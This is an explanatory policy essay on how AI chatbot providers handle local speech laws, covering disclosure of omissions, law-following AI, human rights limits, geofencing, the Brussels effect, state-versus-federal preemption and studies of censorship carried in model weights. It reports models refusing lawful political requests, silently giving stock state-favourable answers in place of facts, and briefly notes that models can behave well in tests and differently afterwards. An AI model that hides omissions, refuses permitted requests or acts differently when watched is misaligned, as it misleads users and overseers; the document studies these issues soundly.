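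The Model Spec gives weaker protection to the discussion of sensitive subjects. In one example, a good response to a question about Tiananmen Square describes the 1989 protests and massacre and mentions that China censors the topic. Changing the subject is a violation. But this example illustrates a "guideline", the lowest level of rule, and the limit on localisation protects only rules above that level. ChatGPT could therefore comply more easily with a country's ban on the topic than with a demand for a false account of it, provided that it told users about the omission.

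### Whom the promises cover

The February policy's promises about objectivity and disclosure apply to products that OpenAI offers directly to consumers, such as ordinary ChatGPT. The Model Spec encourages business customers and organisations with ChatGPT subscriptions to follow the same principles but does not require them to. A version for the Emirati government would probably fall outside these promises. The Estonian pilot might too, as it is part of ChatGPT Edu, a product for educational institutions.

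The Model Spec lets a business customer give its chatbot a point of view, such as opposition to affirmative action. This rule affects the reported political line more than the exception for law does. If the Emirati government is the customer, it might be able to ask for a royalist chatbot without passing any law. The limits that apply everywhere would still rule out manipulation and persecution. A chatbot that helps civil servants draft letters in a loyal tone seems to fall within those limits, but one that taught the monarchy's politics to every schoolchild would be much harder to defend.

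The Model Spec's instruction to reveal legal omissions may fill some of this gap. It is a "system" rule, which OpenAI can override but a business customer can't. An Emirati official could therefore expect a notice when a law removed something from an answer, unless OpenAI decided otherwise. The official would have no similar assurance about a slant that the government had requested as a customer.

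### How to check the disclosure promise

OpenAI says its models may not always follow the Model Spec for several reasons, including that training can lag behind new rules and miss unusual situations. In March 2026, it released tests that measure how well its models comply with each section. Tests that OpenAI runs on its own models can show whether a model follows the disclosure rule, but users in a given country also need to know how the whole product behaves there, including its filters.

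Users can't check this themselves, because an omission without a notice looks like a complete answer. An outside tester could ask the same 500 questions through connections in the Emirates and in Estonia, and look for facts that appear only in the Estonian answers. A model's answers vary randomly, so the tester would need to ask each question many times in each country to learn how much variation is normal. The promise would be broken if a fact was consistently missing from one country's answers and no notice explained its absence.

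The wording of the notice also matters. In a hypothetical example from Semafor, a country prohibits the promotion of LGBTQ+ content, and a user there who asks about gay rights might be told that the request violates the law. That message could frighten the user and wrongly suggest that asking was the crime. Saying that a law restricts what the chatbot may answer would be more accurate and kinder. Microsoft's Copilot made the opposite mistake in 2024, when it replaced answers about elections with a message that gave no reason.

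### How other companies approach local law

xAI's geoblock for Grok simply follows local law, while Anthropic relies more on its model's values. Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude should tell users what it can't help with, even if it can't say why, so that they can look elsewhere. OpenAI's promise is more informative because it includes the reason, but Anthropic's rule applies whether the restriction comes from a law or a business customer. The constitution also sets a nearly absolute standard of honesty, so Claude could decline to discuss the disputed election but should not call it fair if the evidence suggested otherwise. Anthropic also wants conscience to serve as a backstop if laws fail to prevent terrible conduct or change to permit it.

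In 2008, Google and Microsoft helped found the Global Network Initiative, a group of companies, human rights organisations, academics and investors with its own principles for dealing with government demands. Members agree to ask for the legal basis of a demand, interpret it narrowly, challenge it where they can and tell users when a government has restricted content. The principles date from the era of search engines and email, but most apply just as well to chatbots.

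### The case for deferring to local law

O'Keefe and colleagues (2025) make one of the best arguments for obedience in their proposal for law-following AI, meaning AI agents that refuse illegal actions even when the people they work for would benefit. Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, explains that this argument is partly about legitimacy. AI developers are a small and unrepresentative group, so the values they choose have little democratic authority, whereas law comes from a political process meant to reflect a broad consensus. By the same reasoning, Estonia's parliament has a better claim than a company in San Francisco to decide what chatbots may tell Estonians.

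The proposal also warns against "AI henchmen", systems that serve their masters whether or not the orders are legal. A company that ignores laws it considers unjust may also ignore laws it finds inconvenient, and describe both as censorship. The Grok case is an example of this danger, because the Indonesian and Malaysian governments were right to object and the company was slow to accept that they were.

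Hernandez Delgado replies that laws can lag behind society, reflect the prejudices of dominant groups and conflict across borders. O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge these problems. The argument from legitimacy is also much weaker where the people subject to a law had no say in it. Emirati citizens can't vote the monarchy out, so a company that enforces the monarchy's speech rules is not deferring to a democratic choice.

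Defenders of deferring to local law can answer that most laws in undemocratic countries are ordinary ones, such as those against fraud or child abuse, and that people there need those protections too. They can add that a company that ranks governments by legitimacy is using the same unaccountable power that worried O'Keefe and colleagues. These are good reasons to obey undemocratic governments on most subjects, but poor reasons to help them silence criticism, because people who can't criticise their rulers have little chance of changing any other law.

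### Human rights as a limit

International human rights law offers a standard that neither the company nor the government wrote for the case at hand. Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights protects the freedom to seek, receive and impart information. A government may restrict that freedom only by law, and only when necessary to protect other people's rights or reputations, national security, public order, or public health or morals.

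A ban on sexual images of real people without their consent passes this test easily because it protects the people in the pictures. Thailand's law on insulting the monarchy does much worse. The UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the treaty, has expressed concern about such laws in general and holds that prison is never an appropriate penalty for defamation. A company can base its objection on the Committee's view instead of its employees' opinions of the monarchy.

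The treaty binds states, not companies, and the United Arab Emirates has never joined it. The UN's non-binding Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights ask companies to obey local law and, where it conflicts with human rights, to honour those rights as far as they can. Democracies also disagree about which limits on speech are necessary. Germany punishes Holocaust denial, for example, while the United States protects it. A provider's lawyers are not obviously better judges of this than either country's courts.

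The best reply to this objection is that a provider can leave the close cases to local courts and still recognise the clear ones. It can give Germany the benefit of the doubt, because Germans can challenge the law before independent judges and vote for its repeal. It should not give the same benefit of the doubt to a security ministry that secretly orders it to remove all mention of an imprisoned journalist.

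Human rights practice does conflict with law-following AI over how a provider should read the law. Hernandez Delgado points out that an AI that follows only the letter of the law may look for loopholes, but that following its spirit takes moral and social judgment, which brings back the disputes about values that O'Keefe and colleagues had hoped to avoid. A company that followed the spirit of the laws on intimate images would have fixed Grok's app and the "Edit image" button along with the Grok account. But the spirit of a ban on "promoting" homosexuality might be to remove gay people from public view, and the Global Network Initiative's members have promised to interpret such demands narrowly. A provider therefore can't read every law the same way and has to decide first whether a law protects people or silences them.

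### Who should make that decision

The company seems better placed than the model to make that decision. If a model judged each law for itself, one mistaken view would affect millions of conversations, and users could not predict what the model would do. A company can consult lawyers and local groups, publish its decision and reverse it. Hernandez Delgado gives another reason for caution. Models sometimes behave well in tests and differently afterwards, so nobody can be sure that a model trained to break only unjust laws would obey the rest.

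The argument against leaving everything to the company is that companies have investors, and an employee's refusal has often been the last obstacle to an abuse. Anthropic's constitution is meant to keep a limited version of that safeguard. It lets Claude refuse, as a conscientious objector would, to take part in something it finds seriously wrong, but not deceive or sabotage the people it works for. A model that only declines can do less damage by mistake than one that acts against the law on its own initiative.

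### Leaving the market

A provider that won't comply with local law can leave the market, or the government may block its service. The Global Network Initiative's *“Hard” Governance in AI Deployment* lists Russia, Turkey and China among the countries that block certain AI services, for reasons that include national security and control over information.

Leaving keeps a provider from becoming an accomplice and from building tools that a government could use for more than it first requested. Once a filter can remove one banned subject, adding a second takes a few hours, and the provider can no longer claim that the request is technically difficult. If several large providers left together, a government that wanted the economic benefits of AI might reconsider.

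When an AI provider leaves a country over its censorship rules, most of the harm falls on users. If one conversation in 200 touches a banned subject, a provider that stays can still answer the other 199 in full, including questions about medicines, contracts and schoolwork. It would also notify users when something was missing. After Google stopped censoring its search results in mainland China in 2010 and redirected users to its Hong Kong site, most people there were left with domestic search engines that continued to censor. If an AI provider left, its users could likewise move to a local chatbot that omits the same facts without telling them.

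One answer can do more harm than the other 199 do good, for example if the police use the conversation to identify a dissident, so the ratio alone doesn't settle the matter. People also have more alternatives than they did in 2010. Semafor notes that users in strict countries may turn to open models that run on their own computers, and that some of these are becoming small enough for a phone. People who can install such models would lose less if a company withdrew, though the models may be less capable and some carry another country's censorship.

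A provider can also withdraw in part. It could offer the ordinary ChatGPT in a country but decline to build a version for the government, or remove image editing and keep the other features. It could also keep user data out of the country and delete conversations early where the law allows, so the police have less data to demand.

### Where a provider should refuse

The demands that governments make differ in how much they take from users, and in whether users can tell.

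| The law requires the provider to | What happens to the user | Reasonable response |
|---|---|---|
| Stop generating images that harm real people | Loses very little | Comply everywhere, on every product |
| Withhold information, with a notice allowed | Knows that something is missing and can look elsewhere | Comply narrowly and only in that country, and challenge the law if possible |
| Withhold information and hide the fact | Takes a partial answer for a complete one | Refuse |
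| State something false as a fact | Is deceived by a source they trust | Refuse |
| Identify users for their political opinions | May go to prison | Refuse, and hold as little data as possible |

Reasonable people will disagree most about the second row. A strict defender of free expression would refuse there too, at least when a law targets criticism of the government, and would accept that the service might be blocked. The main argument for complying is that people keep a useful service and learn from the notice that a law has limited it. That argument holds only if users actually get these notices, so a provider that relies on it should let outsiders test them.

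The last row also applies in democracies. The Global Network Initiative has documented law enforcement demands for chatbot logs in the United States and Britain, and expects them to spread. Many such demands will concern serious crimes and have a judge's approval, and a provider should usually obey those. But stored conversations could also expose a patient who asked about abortion pills in Louisiana or a student who criticised the king in Thailand. A provider can't hand over conversations it never kept, but some laws require it to keep records, and deleting those would break the law.

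## What happens if one set of rules is applied everywhere?

A provider that doesn't want to sort its users by country can make its model behave the same way for everyone. xAI did this when it stopped Grok's account on X from editing images to undress real people, whatever country the user was in. A provider that does this on every subject has a lowest-common-denominator policy.

A worldwide policy has to satisfy every legislature, so it follows the strictest rule on each point and usually ends up stricter than any one country's law. This is the reverse of a race to the bottom, in which governments loosen their rules to attract companies. The policy is closer to a "lowest common denominator" in the arithmetic sense than in the everyday sense of the weakest standard that everyone will accept. The lowest common denominator of 1/4 and 1/6 is 12, which is larger than 4 or 6 because it has to work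 for both fractions.

### Why a provider might choose it

The provider has only one system to test. If 50 jurisdictions each had ten rules, and keeping only the strictest versions left 50 distinct rules, the provider would need about 150,000 test conversations instead of 1.5 million.

A single policy also needs no location data, so it can't fail because of a wrong network address. Users who hide their location get the same protection as everyone else, and the rules stay the same when someone crosses a state border during a conversation.

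The policy also protects people whose legislators haven't passed such rules. A 14-year-old in a state without a companion chatbot law would get the same break reminders and crisis referrals as one in Washington. As the Grok case showed, a worldwide rule can also protect people other than the user.

If a provider applies one set of rules everywhere, some people lose services that their own law allows. For example, people in Utah would lose AI therapy if the provider applied Illinois's ban there. The provider would also still need some location-specific behaviour, because some places' rules contradict each other and crisis line numbers differ.

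### The Brussels effect

Companies in other industries often follow one jurisdiction's strict rules worldwide, even though no other government has asked them to. *The Brussels Effect* (Bradford, 2012) named this phenomenon after the city where the EU makes many of its rules. The idea extends the older California effect, in which companies that must meet California's strict standards apply them across the United States. Lancieri lists this kind of unilateral influence as one of four possible outcomes for AI rules, along with separate local regimes, harmonisation and a fragmented internet.

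The effect has two forms. In the de facto form, companies change their products everywhere while foreign laws stay the same. In the de jure form, foreign governments copy the rule, sometimes because companies that already comply want their local competitors to face the same costs. Only the de facto form is a lowest-common-denominator policy.

Bradford (2014), in *Exporting Standards*, sets out five conditions for the de facto form. The table applies them to rules on what chatbots say.

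| Condition | Why it matters | Does it hold for chatbot behaviour? |
|---|---|---|
| A large market | Leaving must cost more than complying | Yes for the EU and California, less clearly for a small state |
| Capacity to regulate | Companies must expect penalties | Partly; Ofcom's Grok inquiry was still open after nine months |
| A preference for strict rules | A lenient rule can't satisfy stricter jurisdictions | Yes, but different places are strictest on different subjects |
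| Targets that can't move away | A company can't escape by relocating if its customers stay | Mostly, though some users can run open models at home |
| Non-divisibility | Separate versions must cost more than one, or be impossible | Often not |

The effect sometimes fails because a company does little business in the regulated market. Bradford notes that EU rules on recycling cars changed how Japanese and Korean companies built theirs but made little difference to American carmakers, which sold almost no cars in the EU. Leading American AI companies don't offer their chatbots in mainland China, so Chinese speech rules give them little commercial reason to change how the chatbots behave elsewhere.

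Non-divisibility, where a company cannot or will not offer different versions in different markets, matters most for AI. In the interview *The European Union in a globalised world*, Bradford (2021) says separate versions may be technically difficult, too expensive or legally impossible, as when one regulator blocks a worldwide merger. A company may also reject them to protect its reputation, since customers elsewhere may resent getting less protection than Europeans. Bradford says geo-blocking could weaken the Brussels effect, the spread of EU rules to other markets.

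The cost of a separate version of a chatbot depends on how early in development the provider has to make the change. Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, describe "early forking", in which a company has to change something fundamental early in development and then maintain two products. A rule about training data or the model's robustness could force an early fork. An hourly notice in Washington needs only a timer, and a banned topic may need only a regional filter.

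Siegmann and Anderljung based their forecasts on the draft EU AI Act. They thought companies were particularly likely to comply worldwide with some requirements for high-risk systems, including those on risk management, record-keeping and accuracy. They also suggested that developers of general-purpose models might build in some EU requirements so that other companies' products would comply by default. They saw only a modest chance of worldwide compliance with the duty to tell people that they are dealing with an AI. Companies might comply to protect their reputations, because removing a label elsewhere could look dishonest once users in Europe have seen it.

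This reasoning suggests that companies will apply cheap and popular protections everywhere, along with rules that substantially affect training, but will keep unpopular speech restrictions local. Bradford makes a similar point about social media companies, which do not adopt China's stricter speech rules worldwide because their customers would object. Companies can also withhold a product instead of changing it. Meta launched its AI assistant in the United States in 2023 but kept it out of the EU until March 2025, when it introduced a text-only version there.

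One state's rule can still affect users elsewhere when the law makes it hard to treat users differently. For example, a provider that estimates every user's age to comply with Colorado's rules also triggers Oregon's rules for minors. The provider could avoid this by estimating ages only in Colorado, but it would need a reliable way to tell where users are.

### How small bans add up

Bradford noticed that a company might have to do more than any single regulator demands. If one country is stricter about one aspect of a product and another country is stricter about a second, a company that can't separate its markets has to follow both rules. With many jurisdictions, the combined rules can become much stricter than those of any one jurisdiction.

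Suppose 50 jurisdictions each bar 1% of the replies a chatbot might give. The share barred by a worldwide policy that complies with all 50 bans depends on how much the bans overlap.

| How the bans relate | Calculation | Share barred worldwide |
|---|---|---|
| All 50 bar the same replies | 1% | 1% |
| The bans are independent | 1 − 0.99^50 | About 39.5% |
| No two bans overlap | 50 × 1% | 50% |

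Each reply has a 99% chance of being lawful in any one jurisdiction, and it must be lawful in all 50. If the jurisdictions are independent, meaning that knowing whether one bars a reply doesn't help predict whether another does, the chance that a reply is lawful in all of them is 0.99^50, or about 60.5%.

Real bans partly overlap. If each of 50 jurisdictions barred 1% of replies, made up of 0.8% that all of them bar and 0.2% that it alone bars, applying every ban worldwide would bar 0.8% + 50 × 0.2%, or 10.8%. Even with four-fifths of each ban shared, users would lose almost eleven times as many replies as their own law requires.

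These figures are shares of replies, so they overstate how many questions would go unanswered. A chatbot that can't recommend a particular drug can still explain how to see a doctor. The calculation also leaves out rules that require a chatbot to say something. Fifty required one-sentence notices might all be compatible, but together they could be longer than the answer.

Rules on the most serious harms are largely shared. Nearly every country prohibits sexual images of children, and most developers train their models to refuse help with making weapons or breaking into computers. In *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) call refusals common across the industry "global censorship" and those peculiar to one model "local censorship". They found that OpenAI's o3-mini-high refused about 83% of an existing set of 1,156 prompts on subjects sensitive to the Chinese Communist Party. Many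 of the prompts asked for something harmful, so most of the apparent Chinese restrictions overlapped with ordinary safety rules.

Systems with similar refusal rates can refuse different topics. In *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025) repeatedly asked GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and the Chinese model DeepSeek to repeat Wikipedia text on 421 social issues, and ran the same text through OpenAI's moderation filter. Refusal rates ranged from 1.2% to 3.9%, but DeepSeek refused text on sensitive Chinese topics at high rates, while OpenAI's systems did not. Company refusals are an imperfect guide to the law because companies also refuse things that are legal.

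Restrictions on political speech probably overlap least, because each government mainly protects itself. Thailand's law against insulting the monarchy protects the Thai king, and China's rules protect its national image. If 50 governments each banned criticism of themselves, the result would be close to the last row of the table. A chatbot that applied all 50 bans everywhere could not criticise any of these governments, although each country's own law would allow criticism of the other 49.

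### Who chose the rule?

Under a single policy, people live with rules made by legislators they can't vote out. ITIF, a think tank in Washington, D.C., makes this criticism of the EU in *How the Brussels Effect Hinders Innovation in the Global South* (2026), saying that EU rules spread "without democratic participation by those impacted". It also objects that the rules ignore local conditions.

Bradford rejects the charge of "regulatory imperialism" because the EU writes rules mainly for its own market, and companies extend them abroad because doing so is profitable. That is a fair defence of the EU's motives, but a user in Utah still has no say over a rule from Illinois. Here the strictest jurisdiction ends up legislating for everyone, whereas Germany complained in the Cassis de Dijon case that the most lenient country would.

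The objection is weaker when a rule adds protection and takes little away. Few people in Oregon would object if minors there also received the hourly notice that Washington requires. The objection is much stronger for a ban on information, because users lose access to information that their own legislature chose to leave available.

In three disputes that predate most AI law, courts had to decide how far one jurisdiction's rules may reach beyond its borders. *Google v. CNIL* concerned the EU's "right to be forgotten", which lets people ask a search engine to remove certain links from results for their name. France's data protection authority, CNIL, told Google to remove such links from every version of its search engine worldwide. Google removed them only from its European versions and offered to block them for searches from the person's own country. CNIL fined it €100,000.

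In 2019, the EU's Court of Justice held that EU law did not require Google to remove search links worldwide. The court noted that many countries have no right to such removal, or balance privacy against access to information differently. Google had to remove the links for searches across the EU, and to prevent, or at least seriously discourage, users there from reaching them through another version of its search engine. The court added that EU law didn't forbid a national authority to order worldwide removal in a suitable case. France's highest administrative court annulled Google's fine in 2020.

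The ruling supports geofencing for AI, and its "seriously discourage" standard suggests that a location system need not be perfect. However, a model has no separate French and American versions of what it learned in training, so training it to forget a person would remove that person from its answers everywhere, while a filter could remove the name in Europe alone. Providers don't always limit their filters by location. In late 2024, users found that ChatGPT stopped mid-answer when it was about to print certain names, including Brian Hood, an Australian mayor who had threatened to sue over a false claim that he had gone to prison. The block also affected users outside Australia.

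Canada's Supreme Court took a broader view in *Google v. Equustek* (2017). Equustek, a small technology company in British Columbia, accused a former distributor, Datalink, of relabelling Equustek's products and using its trade secrets to make a competing one. Datalink ignored court orders and kept selling online from an unknown location. Google removed 345 Datalink pages from the Canadian version of its search engine, but Datalink moved its sales to new pages. A local court then ordered Google to remove Datalink's websites from its results worldwide, and the Supreme Court upheld the order by seven votes to two. Most of Datalink's sales were outside Canada, so removing the sites only from Canadian results would have done little.

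The court said that Google could ask for a change if the order made it break another country's law. Google got a ruling from a federal court in California that the order was unenforceable in the United States, then went back to the court in British Columbia. In 2018, that court refused to change the order, because American law allowed Google to list the websites but didn't require it to. Under the strict definition, the two countries' laws did not conflict, even though American users lost search results that their own law protected.

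*Equustek* concerned one dishonest seller and a wrong that most countries recognise. A similar order might be appropriate for a chatbot that helps people make sexual images of a particular woman. It would be much more troubling if a court in one country used the same reasoning to remove criticism of its government from the answers users receive worldwide.

*National Pork Producers v. Ross* (2023) differs because no authority demanded worldwide compliance. California voters had banned the sale of pork from the offspring of sows kept in spaces too small to turn around in. California imports almost all its pork, so farmers elsewhere would bear most of the cost. They argued that the state was effectively regulating farms across the country.

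The US Supreme Court ruled against the farmers. It held that a state law that doesn't discriminate against outsiders isn't unconstitutional just because it has practical effects in other states. The justices disagreed about how to weigh a law's burdens against its benefits. Chief Justice Roberts, writing for four of the nine justices, would have let the case continue, partly because the pork market is so integrated that even farmers who sold nothing in California might have to change their practices.

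The ruling makes it harder to challenge a state's chatbot law by arguing that companies apply it nationwide. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws, including any that unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce. If a provider can show a notice only in Washington by changing a setting, a court may conclude that the provider chose to show it nationwide. Roberts's concern would carry more weight against a rule on how developers train a model, because the same model serves every state.

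### When a model carries its home country's rules abroad

A provider can also end up with a worldwide policy without choosing one. A model trained to follow one country's speech rules may follow them wherever it runs. This matters most for open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights (the numbers learned in training) for anyone to download and adapt.

Naseh and colleagues studied this in R1, a reasoning model that DeepSeek released in January 2025. They collected questions on sensitive Chinese subjects from Reddit, Twitter and a language model, and discarded those that any of three reference models, two from OpenAI and one from Meta, flagged as unsafe. From the remainder, they kept the questions that R1 would not answer properly, about 10,030 in English. R1 openly refused only 2.7% of these. For the rest, it skipped its usual reasoning and gave a stock answer favourable to China.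 Someone who asked about the history of Taiwan's independence movement, for example, read that Taiwan had always been part of China.

The behaviour persisted when people ran R1 on their own computers, so it didn't depend on a filter in DeepSeek's application. It also carried over to other languages. When the team translated the questions, R1 censored 99.57% of them in Chinese, 81.34% in Korean and 61.16% in Farsi. The team had selected questions that R1 censored in English, so these figures are not general refusal rates.

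Pan and Xu (2026) avoided that kind of selection in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* by asking nine models the same 145 questions on Chinese politics, 100 times each. When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60.23% of the prompts, DeepSeek about 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. The American models refused between 0% and 2.8%. Some answers were worse than refusals, such as one Chinese model's description of Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist.

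Regulation is a plausible cause of the gap. The gap shrank on less sensitive subjects, and the version of ChatGLM that refused least predated China's 2023 rules on generative AI. But Pan and Xu caution that their comparison can't prove that regulation is the cause. Decades of censorship have also removed information from the Chinese text that developers use to train models.

Some Russian models follow a similar pattern. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (Noels, Bied and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 models by asking them to describe 2,371 political figures in up to six languages. Only 3.3% of the 156,486 responses were refusals. But GigaChat and YandexGPT refused most often when asked about people born in Russia, and DeepSeek and Qwen when asked about people born in China. Many models showed no such pattern. Google's Gemini, with its default safety filters on, refused most often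 when asked about people from the United States and other developed countries.

Counting refusals can miss cases where a model answers but leaves out important facts. Noels and colleagues therefore also checked whether each model omitted facts that at least 80% of the models mentioned. The Chinese model Wenxiaoyan rarely refused to discuss Chinese figures but often omitted such facts. Its answers were also shorter, which may explain some of the omissions.

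Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test on recent models in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*. They wrote requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity, such as organising a petition, and changed only the place names and the word for the government. The table shows how often the models refused requests in English.

| Models | Set in China | Set in a foreign democracy | Set in an invented place |
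|---|---|---|---|
| Four developed in China | 86.1% | 24.0% | 28.5% |
| Four developed in the United States | 22.9% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| Two smaller open-weight models, one from each country | 36.8% | 22.2% | 22.2% |

Kimi K2.6, for example, gave a practical plan for a petition in a Canadian city but refused to for Chinese cities. The Chinese models also refused 53.7% of requests to organise people in support of the government, so they weren't only refusing requests that opposed it. American models were cautious about China too, with a refusal rate of 22.9%. In a separate comparison of harmful requests, Liu and colleagues found no statistically significant evidence that Chinese models were especially strict about politics in general. The restriction is mostly about China, which is consistent with the argument about political bans and overlap.

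A restriction trained into a model's weights is present in every copy of the model, while a filter on the developer's own service applies only there. Liu and colleagues could not separate the two in their tests. A model's behaviour also depends on the language of the conversation. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* found that this open-weight model's answers agreed with about 26% of Chinese Communist Party talking points in Chinese but only 7% in English, and with very few in Spanish or Arabic.

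There is mixed evidence on whether adapted models inherit these restrictions. In distillation, a developer trains a new model on an existing model's answers. DeepSeek's six distilled versions of R1 censored 0.15% to 0.30% of the 10,030 questions. But when Naseh and colleagues added 30 censored answers about Taiwan to 1,000 training examples, the resulting model censored 191 of 200 new questions about Taiwan. A distilled model therefore seems to inherit the restriction mainly when its training data includes the subject.

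Albergotti (2026), in *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows*, reports a newer result, which suggests that distilled models only weakly inherit censorship from the models they are trained on. CTGT, an American company that sells distilled models, trained one on answers from DeepSeek V4 Flash. The answer from DeepSeek's model was that there was no evidence of detention camps for Uyghurs, while the answer from CTGT's model was that the evidence showed they existed. The test covered 152 pairs of prompts and one pair of models. By contrast, *Guided Intelligence*, from Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency (MPF), reports that developers who built on Chinese models in its tests struggled to remove the official guidance embedded in them. The results may differ partly because a developer who adapts a model keeps its weights, whereas distillation creates a model with its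 own weights.

Rules in one American state could also affect a model's answers elsewhere. Dai and colleagues observed that GPT-5 began refusing to generate text about medication abortion in early September 2025, at about the time Texas legislators passed a bill letting people sue those who mail abortion pills. The timing doesn't show that the bill caused the change. If the bill did cause it, it affected answers in places where the pills are legal.

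A company in Estonia that builds a chatbot on a foreign model could therefore enforce another country's speech rules without knowing it. To check, it can use Liu and colleagues' method of asking the same question about several countries, and compare the answers in every language its customers use. It should look for stock answers and missing facts as well as refusals, because R1 openly refused few of the questions it avoided.

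## Who could harmonise the rules, and what would it take?

A chatbot company in Estonia can test whether a foreign model follows another country's speech rules, but only governments can make the rules more alike. They can do this in four main ways, which differ in who decides, what becomes uniform and how exceptions arise.

| Route | Who decides | What becomes uniform | How exceptions arise |
|---|---|---|---|
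| Preemption by Congress | Both houses of Congress and the president | The subjects the statute covers, in all 50 states | The statute lists them, and courts settle the boundary |
| Near-identical state bills | Each state's legislators and governor, often starting from someone else's draft | Most of the wording, in the states that pass it | Each state amends its own copy |
| A regional law such as the EU AI Act | The European Parliament and a large majority of member governments | Rules for AI systems in 27 countries | Member states may differ only where the law lets them |
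| International standards and agreements | Experts and governments, mostly by consensus | Definitions, test methods and broad principles | Countries decline to adopt the text, or rely on exceptions for morals and public order |

Licensure compacts also depend on identical statutes, but the medical ones leave conduct rules to each state.

### Minimum rules and ceilings

Congress can set a minimum level of protection that states may exceed, or a ceiling that they may not. It has used both in medicine. Federal health privacy rules let states add stricter protections, while federal law on medical devices bars states from adding different safety requirements. Congress can also combine a minimum and a ceiling, so that the federal rule is the only one.

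Suppose Congress required a companion chatbot to remind a minor every two hours that it isn't human. Washington's law requires the reminder every hour, and California's first companion law requires it every three hours.

| What Congress passes | Washington | California | A state with no such law |
|---|---|---|---|
| A minimum | Every hour | Every two hours | Every two hours |
| A ceiling only | Every two hours | Every three hours | No reminder |
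| Both together | Every two hours | Every two hours | Every two hours |
| A ban on state rules, with no federal rule | No reminder | No reminder | No reminder |

A minimum gives no relief to a provider that wants one behaviour nationwide. If F(x) is the set of replies that federal law allows and S_j(x) is the set that state j's own law allows, a reply that is lawful in all 50 states must be in

F(x) ∩ S_1(x) ∩ … ∩ S_50(x).

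A federal minimum, like any added jurisdiction's rules, can only shrink the set of behaviours that every law allows. If it required a reminder every two hours, the provider would still have to show one every hour because of Washington's law. Only a federal ceiling, which would override stricter state rules, would let the provider show it less often. A ceiling could also remove a contradiction, for example by setting one national rule on when to alert parents, so that a provider no longer had to choose between following California's law and Utah's. However, minors in Washington would lose protection their legislators had voted for.

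### The executive order of December 2025

On 11 December 2025, President Trump signed an order that called for a "minimally burdensome" national standard in place of 50 state ones. An executive order directs federal officials and can't repeal a state law. State AI laws therefore remain enforceable unless a court or Congress displaces them, as the law firm ZwillGen pointed out in ZwillGen's *Trump Executive Order Targets State AI Laws* (2025). The text, in the Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), gives federal agencies several ways to put pressure on states instead:

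- The Attorney General had 30 days to set up a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws in court.
- The Commerce Department had 90 days to publish a list of "onerous" state laws, including any that make models alter truthful outputs.
- States on that list would lose access to part of the remaining money in a federal broadband programme, and agencies would consider similar conditions for other grants.
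- The Federal Communications Commission would consider a national disclosure standard for AI models that overrides conflicting state laws.
- The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, would explain when its ban on deceptive practices overrides state rules on what models output.
- Two presidential advisers would draft a preemption law for Congress.

The order's child safety exemption covers only the proposed legislation, although ZwillGen describes child safety as exempt from the preemption efforts. The order does not stop the task force from challenging a companion chatbot law. The White House said it would not target state laws that protect children, according to the Associated Press' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026), but a later administration official could abandon that assurance without violating the order.

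The order had few visible effects in its first six months. Commerce missed its deadline of 11 March 2026, and the law firm Proskauer noted in *What President Trump’s AI Executive Order 14365 Means for Employers* that neither the list nor the notice about broadband money had appeared. The missing list also delayed other steps, because the funding threat depends on it and the communications commission's deadline starts when it is published. By mid-June, the Associated Press reported, the White House had given no indication that it had sued a state over an AI law or withheld any money.

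The task force's legal argument is also difficult, since the pork ruling weakened the claim that a state law is invalid because of its effects elsewhere. *Chiles v. Salazar* might help the task force more, but only against state rules that favour one viewpoint.

### Can complying with a state law deceive users?

The FTC published its proposed policy statement on 1 July 2026, almost four months late. Under the proposal, compliance can be deceptive if the company hides what it has done. The law firm Arnold & Porter's *FTC’s Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) explains the reasoning. AI companies have led people to expect that a system will try to give the best answer to their request, so a company that secretly steers the answers towards some other goal may mislead them. Ordinary factual errors do not count as deception, because they come from the limits of the technology.

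The FTC's *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) applies this reasoning even to steering "done in an effort to comply with state laws", and gives Colorado's AI Act, which deals with automated decisions about people, as the example. Suppose an employer in Denver asks a model to rank 100 job applicants, and the developer has adjusted the model not to disadvantage older people. On the FTC's theory, the developer may be deceiving the employer unless it explains the adjustment prominently, and a sentence buried in the terms of service might not be enough.

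Colorado's law and the FTC's theory do not contradict each other under the strict definition, because the developer can make the adjustment and tell the employer about it. Obeying both would be impossible only if the state law required secrecy. Courts can also displace a state law that obstructs the purpose of a federal one, and Arnold & Porter expect that the FTC might argue that Colorado's law does this by encouraging steering that is hard to disclose fully. That argument seems weaker, because it relies on what companies might do rather than on what the state requires.

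The Massachusetts Attorney General (2026) objected on 31 July, together with the attorneys general of 19 other states and the District of Columbia. They argued that a model has no neutral output to distort, because developers already shape its answers through their choice of data and training. They also argued that people expect the products they buy to comply with the law, and denied that the FTC could override state law by issuing a statement. In a 1986 case about telephone regulation, the Supreme Court held that an agency can preempt state law only within the authority Congress has given it. The FTC concedes that its statute doesn't expressly preempt anything. EPIC (2026) also argued that the FTC lacks the authority to override state law.

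The states have the better argument about authority, though the FTC has a reasonable point about disclosure. Most companion chatbot rules would survive even if courts accepted the FTC's theory, because a notice that the user is talking to an AI makes a product more truthful, and a crisis line number doesn't change any facts. But if a provider trimmed an American user's answer to please a foreign government and didn't tell the user, the FTC's reasoning would apply more naturally than it does to a hiring tool in Colorado.

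### How states responded

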